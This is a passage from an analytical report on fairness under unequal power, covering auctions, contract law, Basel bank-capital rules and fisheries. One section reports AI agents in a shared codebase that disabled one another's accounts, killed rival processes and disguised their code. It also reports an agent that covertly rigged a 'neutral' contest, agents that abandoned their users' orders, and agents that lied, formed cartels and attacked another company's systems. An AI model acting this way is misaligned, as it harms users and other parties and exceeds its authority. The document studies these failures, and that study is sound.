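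Equal budgets also do not make agents equally skilled. Tomašev and colleagues accept that more capable agents may bid more effectively or get more out of what they win. The auction's design can reduce the bidding advantage. If agents submit secret bids for a single item and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, each agent does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to its user, so a cleverer strategy gives no advantage. This method is harder to extend to items that are worth more together, because an agent may need to state a value for every combination, and ten items can form 1,023 combinations.

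Financial markets have faced similar limits. In *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, Aldridge (2026) describes how successive technologies moved the main constraint on market design from traders' rationality to speed, then to control over transaction order, and then to how much participants can report. A batch auction, for example, collects orders for a short time and settles them together. A trader therefore gains little by being a millisecond faster, but prices take longer to reflect new information.

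Tomašev and colleagues point out that the auction leaves out people who have no agent or do not want one. In an ordinary agent market, these people may also be at a disadvantage when they write their own listings. Baronchelli cites a study by Laurito and colleagues in which language models choosing between comparable products or papers favoured descriptions written by language models, more strongly than human evaluators did. Equal budgets also assume that the resource is available to share, which may not be true when one participant controls it, as can happen in a fishery.

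### What the law on unequal bargaining covers

Courts generally hold people to bad bargains, and the exceptions are mostly for more extreme cases than Project Deal. The leading American case is *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965). A store in Washington had sold Ora Lee Williams household goods on instalments, under a clause that kept a balance owing on every item until she had paid for all of them. When she fell behind after buying a stereo, the store tried to take back everything she had bought since 1957. The appeal court held that courts may refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract, which it described as one that combines a lack of meaningful choice for one party with terms that unreasonably favour the other. It sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether these contracts were unconscionable.

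A price alone can be unconscionable, but usually only if it is extreme. In *Jones v. Star Credit Corp.* (1969), a New York court intervened when buyers on welfare had agreed to pay $900, before credit charges, for a freezer worth at most $300. Overpaying by an eighth because the other side has a better agent is far less extreme. English judges have also declined to adopt Lord Denning's 1974 proposal that courts should give relief for inequality of bargaining power in general. The House of Lords questioned the need for any such principle in 1985.

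Under the European Union's 1993 directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts, a term that the parties did not negotiate individually is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in their rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. The consumer does not have to show extreme pressure, and is not bound by an unfair term. The directive also protects consumers who do not know that they have been wronged. Consumer organisations can challenge standard terms before a particular customer complains, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that a national court with the necessary facts must consider whether a term is unfair even if the consumer never raises the point.

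But this protection would not cover the losses in Project Deal, because it applies to consumers dealing with businesses, not to colleagues selling their own belongings. It also does not let courts review whether a price was fair if the contract states it in plain language. The requirement about individual negotiation could hurt people with weak agents. If a consumer's agent haggles over a refund clause and accepts a poor one, the seller can argue that the parties negotiated the clause individually and that the directive does not apply. A consumer who clicked "accept" on the seller's standard form would still have the directive's protection.

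## Bank capital rules: one safety requirement for differing appetites for risk

A bank that makes bad loans can lose other people's money as well as its own, whereas a person who accepts a bad bargain mostly loses their own. Regulators therefore limit a bank's risks even when the bank and its customers are content with their contracts.

Most of the money a bank lends comes from depositors and other creditors, whom it has to repay in full. The rest is the bank's capital, which comes from shareholders and from profits the bank has kept. Capital is therefore a way of funding loans, not cash held in a vault. When borrowers default, the shareholders take the loss first. A bank that has lent $100 and has $8 of capital can lose $8 before it owes more than it owns.

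Without regulation, banks tend to fund too little of their lending with shareholders' money. Governments insure deposits and sometimes rescue large banks, so depositors have little reason to ask what a bank does with their money. Shareholders keep the profits from risky lending, while the insurer or the taxpayer bears part of the losses. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes capital requirements as a way to make banks bear more of the cost of their own failures.

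### One weight for nearly every company

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agreed on the first international minimum for bank capital in 1988. Under this agreement, now called Basel I, a bank needed capital of at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets, calculated by multiplying the value of each asset by a fixed weight and adding up the results. The weight was 0% for cash and most rich countries' government debt, 50% for home mortgages and 100% for nearly all loans to companies.

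A $100 loan to a company therefore required $8 of capital, whether the company was safe or shaky. In an invented example, deposits cost the bank 3% a year, safe borrowers pay 5% and shaky ones pay 7%. One year in ten is bad, and the bank then loses $2 on each $100 of safe loans and $22 on each $100 of shaky ones.

| Per $100 lent, with $8 of capital | Safe loans | Shaky loans |
|---|---|---|
| Profit in a good year | $2.24 | $4.24 |
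| Profit in a bad year | $0.24 | −$17.76 |
| Average profit, counting every loss | $2.04 | $2.04 |
| Shareholders' average, if they can lose only $8 | $2.04 | $3.02 |

Counting all losses, the two kinds of loan are equally profitable on average. But in a bad year the shaky lender's shareholders lose only their $8, and the deposit insurer covers the other $9.76. A cautious bank may still choose safe borrowers, because lending to them is profitable even in a bad year. A bank that is indifferent to risk, or likes it, will choose shaky ones. The 8% requirement, or $8 here, is more than the safe lender needs to survive a bad year and less than half of the roughly $17.50 the shaky lender would need.

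### Letting banks measure their own risk

The committee responded in 2004 with Basel II, which gave banks two ways to calculate the requirement. The standard approach kept the 100% risk weight for companies without a credit rating. Banks with good enough systems could instead use their own models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. In an advanced version, they also estimated how much they would lose if the borrower defaulted. A formula then converted the estimates into a risk weight, based on the losses expected in a year so bad that it should occur only once in a thousand years.

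Like strict liability, Basel II drew on knowledge that the authorities lacked. But it based a bank's capital requirement on the harm the bank predicted rather than the harm that happened. Supervisors had to approve each model and could demand changes if its predictions proved wrong. Even so, the rules specified no penalty for a model that performed badly, as *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) points out.

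A slightly lower estimate of default risk can save a bank a lot of capital. In the German data that Behn and colleagues studied, the median estimated default probability was 0.38%, which meant $5.19 of capital for each $100 of unsecured lending. If the true probability was 0.49%, the right amount was $5.85. The difference between those probabilities is about one extra default a year among 900 borrowers, which a supervisor could easily attribute to bad luck. For a riskier American loan, Plosser and Santos calculate that lowering the estimate from 1.5% to 0.8% reduces the risk weight from 90% to 75%, and therefore the capital from $7.20 to $6.00.

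### Two estimates of the same borrower

Behn and colleagues could test whether banks used this freedom to their advantage because Germany introduced the models gradually. Only 45 of 1,603 banks applied to use them, but those 45 held about half of the loans by number. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, which took up to five years. While a portfolio awaited approval, the bank reported default estimates for it, but these did not affect the bank's capital requirement.

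A company might therefore have loans from two of these banks, with its estimated default probability determining the capital requirement at only one of them. Both banks were estimating the chance that the company would default within a year. For the same company in the same year, the estimates were 22% to 29% lower at banks where they determined the requirement.

The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, even when lending to the same company. This suggests they knew about the risk and left it out of the estimates. Supervisors did not see the interest rates, so they could not make the same comparison.

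Loans under the models defaulted more often than the banks estimated in every year from 2008 to 2012, through both a recession and a recovery. For loans at the same 45 banks that had not yet moved to the models, the estimates were about right or slightly too high. The table groups the loans under the models by the default probability the bank reported.

| Reported default probability | Actual default rate, as a multiple of the reported one | Capital per €100 on reported figures | Capital per €100 on actual defaults |
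|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Part of this pattern would appear even if all the errors were unintentional, because a bank that underestimates a loan's risk puts it in a lower group. But unintentional errors would also tend to make the estimates in the top group too high, and those estimates were too low as well. Using actual default rates, Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, 76% more than the rules required.

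The banks with the most to gain underestimated the probability of default the most. Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities for the same company, and so did banks that depended more on lending for their income. Behn and colleagues do not accuse them of fraud. Banks didn't lower their estimates when they moved an existing loan to the new system, because supervisors would have noticed the drop. The gap was widest for loans made after the reform, where a loan officer could leave out unfavourable impressions of a company's managers or prospects.

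Small banks lost out as well. A risk model costs about the same to run whether a bank makes a thousand loans or a million, so only large banks adopted such models. Those banks then increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others. In effect, Basel II offered a choice of two regimes, and the stronger banks got the lighter requirement and supplied most of the evidence for it.

### When the estimates differ honestly

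Banks can disagree about a borrower's risk without manipulating their estimates. They have different records of past defaults, and defaults by safe companies are so rare that even decades of data are consistent with several reasonable estimates. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared estimates from nine large American banks for the same loans. The banks often differed substantially on the probability of default, but only a few gave systematically higher or lower estimates than the others.

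Competition can also produce underestimates when banks honestly disagree. Suppose a company's true default probability is 1%, and three banks estimate it at 0.6%, 1% and 1.4%, which is right on average. The most optimistic bank offers the cheapest loan and wins the business, so the regulator sees only the 0.6% estimate. Behn and colleagues accept that this winner's curse may explain some of their results. But it does not fit the interest rates well, because a bank that wins through optimism should charge less.

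Plosser and Santos avoided much of this problem by studying syndicated loans, which several banks share. They took 15 banks' quarterly risk estimates for 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013 and compared each with the median for the same loan. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median and another's averaged 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. On average, a bank's estimates were 0.07 percentage points lower for each percentage point less in its capital ratio.

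That might be a sign of boldness rather than gaming. A bank that is relaxed about risk may hold little capital and also sincerely believe that its borrowers will repay. Plosser and Santos tested this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removed the effect of any lasting difference in attitude between banks. A bank's risk estimates still fell when its capital did. This link was stronger for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less, and for loans that made up a larger share of the bank's portfolio. The estimates of thinly capitalised banks also explained less of the interest those banks charged, which suggests that the estimates left out information the banks had used to set their rates.

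The two studies disagree about where the bias is worst. Behn and colleagues found it among the safest borrowers, where they say a small cut in a low estimate saves the most capital. Plosser and Santos found it among the riskiest, and their explanation is that a high estimate needs a bigger cut to save the same amount. Incentives could produce either pattern, so neither is strong evidence of gaming by itself. Comparing different banks' estimates for the same borrower or loan gives more convincing evidence, though some of the American banks were still in a trial period when their estimates did not yet affect their required capital.

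### Limits on what a model can save

The committee agreed on Basel III in 2010, after the financial crisis, and still let banks use their own models. But it added a leverage ratio, which requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total assets, without risk weights. In 2017 it added an output floor, which means the risk-weighted assets a bank calculates with its models may not fall below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. The European Union began phasing in the floor in January 2025.

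Suppose that honestly built models would give safe corporate loans a risk weight of 30% and risky ones 130%, and that a bank makes only one kind of loan. The table shows how much capital the bank needs for each $100 it lends.

| Requirement | Safe loans | Shaky loans | Shaky loans that the bank reports as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I | $8.00 | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| Own models alone | $2.40 | $10.40 | $2.40 |
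| Leverage ratio alone | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Own models with the leverage ratio and the floor | $5.80 | $10.40 | $5.80 |

With models alone, a false report reduces the capital the shaky lender must hold by $8.00. With the two limits in place, it reduces it by $4.60, and a lower estimate would not reduce it further. But the limits also require the safe lender to hold $5.80 instead of $2.40. That lender now has a reason to add some riskier loans, because they need no extra capital until the models' total reaches the floor.

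The floor applies to a bank's whole portfolio, not to each loan. A bank whose modelled requirement is well above the floor can still lower that requirement by understating its risks. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set the floor at 100% of the requirement under the standard approach, rather than 72.5%, so a bank's models can raise its requirement but never take it below that level.

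### Are simple rules harder to game?

These repairs leave the models in place and add to the rulebook. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, argued in a 2012 speech that regulators should instead remove the models and shorten the rulebook. A dog catches a frisbee by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant, which requires no physics. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), the published version of the speech, contrasts this rule with the Basel agreements, which grew from 30 pages to 347 and then to 616.

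They object to complexity for two reasons. First, it lets banks game the rules, since nobody outside a large bank can check the thousands of default estimates behind its capital requirement. Second, even if every bank were honest, the estimates would rest on perhaps 20 to 30 years of data, barely the length of one crisis cycle, and a complicated model that closely fits such a short record may reflect chance events rather than lasting patterns.

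The speech also tested the argument on about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. In the crisis that followed, 37 of them failed or needed government help. Before the crisis, these banks' risk-weighted capital ratios were not significantly different from the survivors', but their leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average. The leverage ratio, though cruder, was therefore the better predictor.

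Among about 8,500 mostly small American banks, by contrast, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not reliably do so. Haldane and Madouros suggest that complicated measures may work better for simple banks. They also mention an explanation less favorable to their own position. American banks already faced a leverage limit, which may have led them to choose riskier assets, and a risk-weighted measure would reflect that.

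This second explanation is the main reply to Haldane. A leverage limit requires the same capital for a government bond as for a loan to a failing company, so a bank that wants more risk can take it without raising any capital. The leverage ratio may have predicted failures well among large banks partly because few of them were managing their business around it. Making it the main requirement would give banks a reason to do so, which could weaken its link with safety. Kwak (2012) describes the wider dispute as one between people who want simple rules because they are easier to monitor and people who think a complicated world needs complicated rules, and complains that it had mostly been a shouting match.

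Haldane and Madouros accept the point about hidden risk, and propose giving the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted ratio equal standing. This makes sense because the two fail in different circumstances. A false default estimate does not change the leverage ratio, while a move into riskier loans raises the risk-weighted requirement if the bank reports it truthfully. A bank that takes more risk and hides it can still meet both requirements with only the minimum capital set by the leverage ratio. That minimum therefore matters a great deal, and 3% is low. Haldane and Madouros estimate that the large banks would have needed more than 7% to guard against failure in the crisis.

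They also want fewer, more experienced supervisors who would use a shorter rulebook and rely more on judgement. That would replace some rules with a standard, like the one in negligence law.

### A simple option for small banks

A regulator can offer different systems to different banks. Since 2020, small American banks have been able to opt out of risk weights. Under the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), a bank qualifies if it has less than $10 billion in assets, does little trading, and has limited off-balance-sheet commitments. If its capital exceeds a set share of its total assets, the regulators treat it as meeting the ordinary requirements, and it no longer has to calculate or report risk-weighted ratios. In 2026 they lowered that share from 9% to 8%.

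The ordinary rules and the simple one form a menu, because banks of different sizes have reasons to choose differently. Suppose a bank has $500 million in assets with an average risk weight of 75%, and the ordinary rules require capital of 8% of risk-weighted assets. The bank needs $30 million under the ordinary rules and $40 million under the simple one. If capital costs three percentage points a year more than deposits, the extra $10 million costs $300,000 a year. A bank ten times the size would pay $3 million. If opting in saves either bank $400,000 a year by removing the need to calculate risk weights, the small bank gains from it and the larger one does not.

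Banks' choices fit this account. In mid-2025, about half of the qualifying banks with less than $1 billion in assets had opted in, compared with a quarter of those with between $1 billion and $10 billion. Many banks need no extra capital to opt in, because they already hold more than enough. The median bank that had opted in held capital equal to 11.9% of its assets.

The regulators can verify most of the entry conditions from a bank's accounts, without asking how risky it thinks its loans are. That removes the opening for false default estimates, but it also lets some banks with risky assets hold less capital than the ordinary rules require. In the example, a bank with an average risk weight of 120% would need capital equal to 9.6% of its assets under the ordinary rules, and only 8% under the simple one. Few banks have such a high average, since mortgages and government debt carry low weights.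 Still, before the simple requirement was lowered from 9% to 8%, a bank needed an average weight above 112.5% to benefit, and now any bank with an average above 100% does.

Regulators estimated that 84% of small banks qualified under the 9% requirement, but only 48% of those had joined. A bank just above the minimum risks having to return to risk-weighted reporting after one bad year. The lower requirement gives it a larger margin and lets 95% of small banks qualify. A bank that stops meeting the conditions also now has four quarters to meet them again instead of two, though it may use no more than eight such quarters in five years.

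### American rules in late 2026

The regulators finalised the small-bank change on 23 April 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies finalize changes to enhance community bank leverage ratio* (2026), and it took effect on 1 July. *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve is due to vote on the rules for larger banks on 10 December. The largest banks now calculate their requirement twice, once by the standard approach and once with their own models. The regulators' March proposal would replace both with a single, more detailed calculation, phased in over five years.

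The March proposal would also cut large banks' capital requirements by about 5%, whereas an earlier version might have raised them by 20%, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026). For banks with less than $100 billion in assets, regulators estimate a cut of 7.1%, according to Gayed. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that finishing the rules would help banks plan their capital over the long term.

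Dropping the second calculation would give the largest American banks less to gain from optimistic default estimates. Their requirements would then depend more on how well the regulators' categories separate safe borrowers from risky ones. A bank with an appetite for risk would look for the highest-paying loans within each category, as it could under Basel I.

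## AI agents with incompatible instructions in one codebase

In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, three AI agents differed only in their goals, and no outcome could satisfy all their instructions. They ran on the same model, so they had the same abilities and presumably the same attitude to risk.

Three agents each had to migrate the same backend from Python to a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. Each agent had its own machine, and the backend was on a fourth machine that all three could change. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in real-world use. It ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model it tested.

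### From overwritten work to sabotage

When agents found that their work had been replaced, those on every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, though the others might simply have had different instructions. They began to sabotage the others' work and protect their own, using increasingly aggressive methods. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down competing software, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Because the three agents were copies of one another, an agent that misread the situation was probably facing two others that had misread it in the same way.

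Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to take any further part |
| Truce | All the agents agreed to a resolution, such as standing down |
| Unsettled | The agents reached none of these within four hours |

Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or stayed unsettled. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 episodes ended in a truce. When agents made peace, it was often because they realised that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. Many left apologies in the codebase, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene.

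The 98% describes how the episodes ended, and the agents often behaved worse along the way. Agents on Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, often locked the others out before resolving the conflict. In some episodes, one agent had already won by force, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative, and that they can take forceful action more quickly. *Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) reports similarly mixed results for teams with a shared task. Teams behaved less safely than single agents, but the gap did not clearly grow or shrink with capability. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another.

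Passivity has much the same result for users as force, because the codebase ends up in the language of the last agent still working. An agent that only refuses to escalate therefore leaves the codebase to the most aggressive agent. The truces may also depend on every agent being willing to make one. Each episode used three copies of one model, so the results don't show what would happen if a Mythos 5 agent stood down and an Opus 4.6 agent did not.

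### A contest with a likely winner

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the dispute with a tournament. They compared how well the application performed in each language and adopted the winner for the codebase. In the case Anthropic describes, the agent told to use Rust, a language known for fast programs, worked out in advance that Rust would probably win. It looked for measures that would seem neutral to the other agents but still favour Rust, and warned itself not to be caught "metric shopping". In its private reasoning, it called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

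This contest has some merit because it replaced sabotage with a test that all three agents agreed to and could check. Speed is also an advantage in a backend, so a result that favours Rust isn't necessarily biased.

But agreement is weak evidence of fairness when the alternative is an endless fight. Suppose each user gains 3 if the backend ends up in their language, 1 if it ends up in another, and 0 if the fight goes on. The table compares drawing lots with a contest that Rust has a 90% chance of winning and the other two languages a 5% chance each.

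| Procedure | Rust user's average | Go user's average | TypeScript user's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Draw lots | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Contest | 2.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The Go and TypeScript agents do better by accepting the contest than by continuing to fight, even if they are almost certain to lose the contest. The contest creates no more value than drawing lots would, but it shifts some of the value to the Rust user because the Rust agent proposed how to decide.

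The contest could still be better than a lottery if it selected the language that best suited the users, but that depends on what it measures. A user might have chosen TypeScript because their staff can maintain it, or Go because the rest of their software uses it, and a speed test doesn't account for either reason. The Rust agent gamed a procedure that looked impartial. A fairer contest would take its measures from the users before any agent had estimated who would win.

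The agents may also have lacked the authority to hold a contest. Baronchelli borrows a distinction from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes between an actor, who acts for someone else, and the author, who owns what the actor does. When an actor makes an agreement within its authority, the agreement binds the author. An order to move a backend to Go authorizes an agent to write Go code, but it probably doesn't authorize the agent to agree to a backend in Rust. On this view, the contest might bind the agents but would not bind their users. It was therefore not a fair norm for those users, although it was much better than the sabotage it replaced.

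The losing agents' willingness to give way could itself be a fault. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) warns that agents have learned to help whoever they are talking to, which is wrong when they deal with other parties on a user's behalf. But the sabotage started with an agent that never gave way. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes this as a difficult trade-off for developers, who want agents to keep to their assigned goals when a group pulls them elsewhere, but not so eagerly that they take extreme action or resist correction.

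Training against one of these faults can make the other worse. Anderson reports that Claude began to lie, form cartels and threaten rivals in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this to training in business and in resisting adversarial agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out. A group of OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems, and OpenAI believes that training them to work under an orchestrator had made them more likely to defer to other agents.

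A losing agent could avoid both faults by stopping work, saving its Go version in a separate branch, telling its user about the conflict and waiting for an answer. The user loses some time but still makes the decision.

### When cooperative agents disagree about fairness

The three agents had conflicting orders, but agents can also fail to agree when each wants a fair result. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) studied agents that differ over which principle to use when choosing among outcomes that would benefit everyone. They called this normative disagreement.

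Suppose two companies' agents must choose between plan X and plan Y for shared software. Plan X gives one company 9 and the other 2, while plan Y gives each company 5. If the agents fail to agree, each company gets 1. The Nash product multiplies the two companies' gains over not agreeing, so it is (9 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 8 for X and (5 − 1) × (5 − 1) = 16 for Y.

| Outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total | Lower payoff | Nash product |
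|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 9 | 2 | 11 | 2 | 8 |
| Plan Y | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 16 |
| Coin toss between X and Y | 7 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 15 |
| No agreement | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that wants the largest total will insist on X, while one that cares about equality or the Nash product will insist on Y. If neither gives way, each gets 1, which is less than it would get under either plan.

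The agents can fail to agree even if neither is selfish. Agent 1 might hold out for Y because it is equal, although X would give it 9. Agent 2 might hold out for X because it creates more in total, although X would give it only 2. Each is then arguing against its own interest, and they still end up with 1 each. The coin toss that solved the choice between two restaurants doesn't solve this problem. There it treated both diners equally without reducing the total, but here it does worse than X on the total and worse than Y on the other two measures.

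An agent can also manipulate these principles by misreporting its payoffs. If agent 2 doubles all its reported payoffs, the total becomes 13 for X and 15 for Y, so an agent that maximises the total switches to Y. Doubling doesn't change which plan has the higher Nash product, but a false claim about what an agent would get without an agreement can. If agent 1 claims that it would get 4, the Nash product becomes 5 for X and 4 for Y, which switches the choice to X.

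An agent that has locked the others out of a codebase can do well without an agreement, so it does not need to bluff. Terms that look fair by the Nash product may then reward the lockout. This is a reason to check whether the agent restored the others' access before they negotiated a truce or only afterwards.

Some demands don't deserve accommodation. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a choice between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second agent gets slightly more from the second outcome, but no impartial principle would support it, so if the agent insists on that outcome, it is only pursuing its own interest. The Rust agent's proposal would be harder to dismiss on these grounds, since an impartial judge could also want the fastest backend.

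### Agents that accept more than one principle

Stastny and colleagues tested the problem with small learning programs, years before language-model agents shared codebases. They trained the programs in pairs, then matched them with partners from other training runs. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the new pairs usually cooperated. In games with several defensible ways to cooperate, the new pairs did slightly worse than the original pairs when both programs followed the same principle, and much worse when they followed different principles.

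In one of the games, players collected coins on a grid. The joint strategy with the highest total favoured one player, so a program whose objective included equality sometimes let the other player take an extra coin to make up the difference. A program whose objective was only the total could treat taking that coin as cheating and punish it. The agents in Anthropic's experiment similarly mistook conflicting orders for hostility.

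To prevent this, Stastny and colleagues built norm-adaptive policies, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. Each policy has a list of acceptable principles. If its partner seems to be following a different principle from that list, the policy picks again from the list at random. It punishes its partner only for behaviour that looks like real cheating. In the simpler of their two bargaining games, coordination failed only when the two policies' lists had no principle in common. Coordination also improved in the coin game when at least one player was adaptive.

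A stubborn partner can exploit this flexibility. In the example of the two plans, suppose agent 2 accepts either the largest total or equality, and agent 1 accepts only the largest total. Agent 2 will keep changing its mind until it settles on X, and will get 2. Agents that expect this have a reason to appear stubborn, and two stubborn agents again get 1 each. Stastny and colleagues consider this trade-off fundamental, since an agent that adapts to everyone can't also be safe from exploitation.

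Their programs also knew each other's payoffs exactly, which agents from different companies would not. The programs could not discuss principles, and a fixed procedure determined when they switched. Language-model agents can explain what they want and why, so we might expect them to do better.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which talking was often not enough to resolve conflicts between agents. Three agents, representing an East Asian, a South Asian religious and a modern Western community, had ten rounds to plan a cultural festival. The East Asian community's agent wanted a large performance at midday, when the religious community's agent required absolute silence. The religious community's agent also wanted people to remove their shoes in sacred areas, but the Western community's agent insisted on shoes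 for safety.

A fourth agent summarised the positions after each round and scored the group's progress out of 10, with 8 counting as success. When it only summarised, one of three runs passed 8, and only sporadically. The other two stayed near 5. In one of them, the East Asian community's agent moved its performance an hour earlier, but the group still found no stable plan. When the fourth agent also proposed compromises, such as flooring that would be safe without shoes, all three runs passed 8 and mostly reached 9 or 10.

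The experiment had only three runs of each kind, and the fourth agent graded plans it had helped write. Still, the results suggest that a mediator can help without the power to impose a decision. It helps by finding options the other agents missed, and a dispute over a codebase may have few of these. Agents can keep three versions in separate branches while they wait, but somebody has to choose between them if the live service can run only one.

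### Who decides when the agents have different owners

When one organisation owns all the agents, it can make that choice itself or put one agent in charge. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) compared groups in which every user had their own agent with groups in which one agent served everyone, using everyday tasks such as sharing a budget or placing a group food order. Separate agents produced worse results for the group in all four settings. Some stalled as the team grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about what other people wanted. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped when the agents shared a budget. Jones likewise found that a designated safety lead, or a written safety specification from a coordinator, made teams behave as safely as single agents. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably do so.

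A single agent that serves everybody still needs a rule for deciding whose wishes prevail. Without one, it may favour whoever writes most assertively, according to *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026). A user who wrote that the backend "must" be in Rust could then override one who would "prefer" Go. Competing companies are also unlikely to accept a coordinator that one of them controls. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *risks and controls for multi agent systems report* (2026) warns that interactions between organisations' agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

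Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. Baronchelli prefers several institutions with different powers, as in markets, to Hobbes's single sovereign, and asks whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach someone with the authority to put it right. For shared software, this might mean letting the hosting service freeze disputed changes while a separate body decides who is entitled to make them.

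Qian, Fang and Li (2026), in *MPAC*, propose that the owners settle disputes themselves, through a protocol they adopt before their agents start work. They give the example of two engineers whose agents edit the same code, where neither engineer has authority over the other's agent. In the migration dispute, a strict version of the protocol would work roughly like this:

1. Each agent announces which files it plans to change, and why, before it changes anything.
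2. The software that runs the session detects that the three plans overlap and reports a conflict to everyone involved.
3. The agents acknowledge the conflict, and can accept or dispute one another's positions.
4. If nobody resolves the conflict within a time limit, the disputed files freeze and no agent can make new changes to them.
5. The owners, or an arbiter they have agreed on, decide. The protocol records who made the decision.

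With the first step, Anthropic's agents would have learned that the others had different orders. The last step leaves the choice of language to people with the authority to make it. In a test with three agents reviewing code, coordination took 3 seconds with the protocol and about 69 seconds when a person mediated between the agents one at a time. The test measured speed, so it doesn't show whether rival owners would accept an arbiter's decision.

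The two proposals differ most in whom they protect. A protocol protects only the owners who adopt it. An owner whose agent is likely to win by force has little reason to join, and people who use the software have no say in what the owners agree. Baronchelli's institutions could hear complaints from outsiders, but somebody would first have to create the institutions and give them power over companies that might resist. For a shared codebase, a protocol seems better, because the owners usually know one another and can refuse access to any agent that doesn't follow it. A protocol is less suitable for markets, where agreements between agents can raise prices for people who weren't involved.

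## Shared fisheries: equal quotas when one member has more power

Boats that share a fishery can all do well for years as long as together they leave enough fish to breed, unlike the three agents in the codebase, which wanted incompatible things. A fishery is a common-pool resource, which *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) defines as one that many users share, that regenerates over time, and that is hard to exclude anyone from. Pastures and groundwater are other examples. AI agents that share tools and finite resources form artificial commons of the same kind, according to *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*.

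A crew keeps all of any extra fish it catches, while every crew shares the loss of breeding stock. Each crew therefore has a reason to overfish, even if all of them would earn more if they all held back. The ecologist Garrett Hardin called this the tragedy of the commons in 1968. The simplest norm against overfishing is an equal quota for every boat, but one powerful member can make that norm fail.

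### Rules that fishing communities make for themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for showing that many communities avoid the tragedy without a private owner or a government in charge. Ostrom's *Beyond Markets and States*, the prize lecture, reviews decades of this work. From comparing commons that lasted with commons that failed, Ostrom drew up a list of design principles. Four of them matter most when members are unequal:

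- The rules suit local conditions, and what members may take is in proportion to what they put in.
- Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
- The members, or people who answer to them, monitor both the users and the resource.
- Sanctions are graduated, so a first or minor offence brings a small penalty and repeated or serious offences bring larger ones.

Ostrom's 1990 book describes a fishery at Alanya, in Turkey, where some fishing spots were much better than others. Each September the fishers drew lots for a starting spot, and every boat then moved one spot a day. Nobody had to measure a catch, and a fisher whose turn it was at a good spot would notice an intruder.

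*Learning from regulatory failure*, by DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, describes graduated sanctions that involve more than rising fines. In the most durable cases, communities hold hearings where offenders can explain themselves, give a warning first, and penalise only those who persist. Hearings help a mixed group because they can reveal whether someone broke the rule through need, misunderstanding or bad faith.

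In earlier laboratory experiments by the same researchers, groups complied better with fines and conservation agreements they had voted for, and poorly when the vote went against what members wanted. In their later experiment, 288 students managed a simulated resource for real money. Groups that had seen members abuse sanctions later built better enforcement systems, but only if someone prompted them to discuss whether and why to punish. Without that prompt, they tended to keep their initial misconceptions.

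### People who share a pool with a boss or a king

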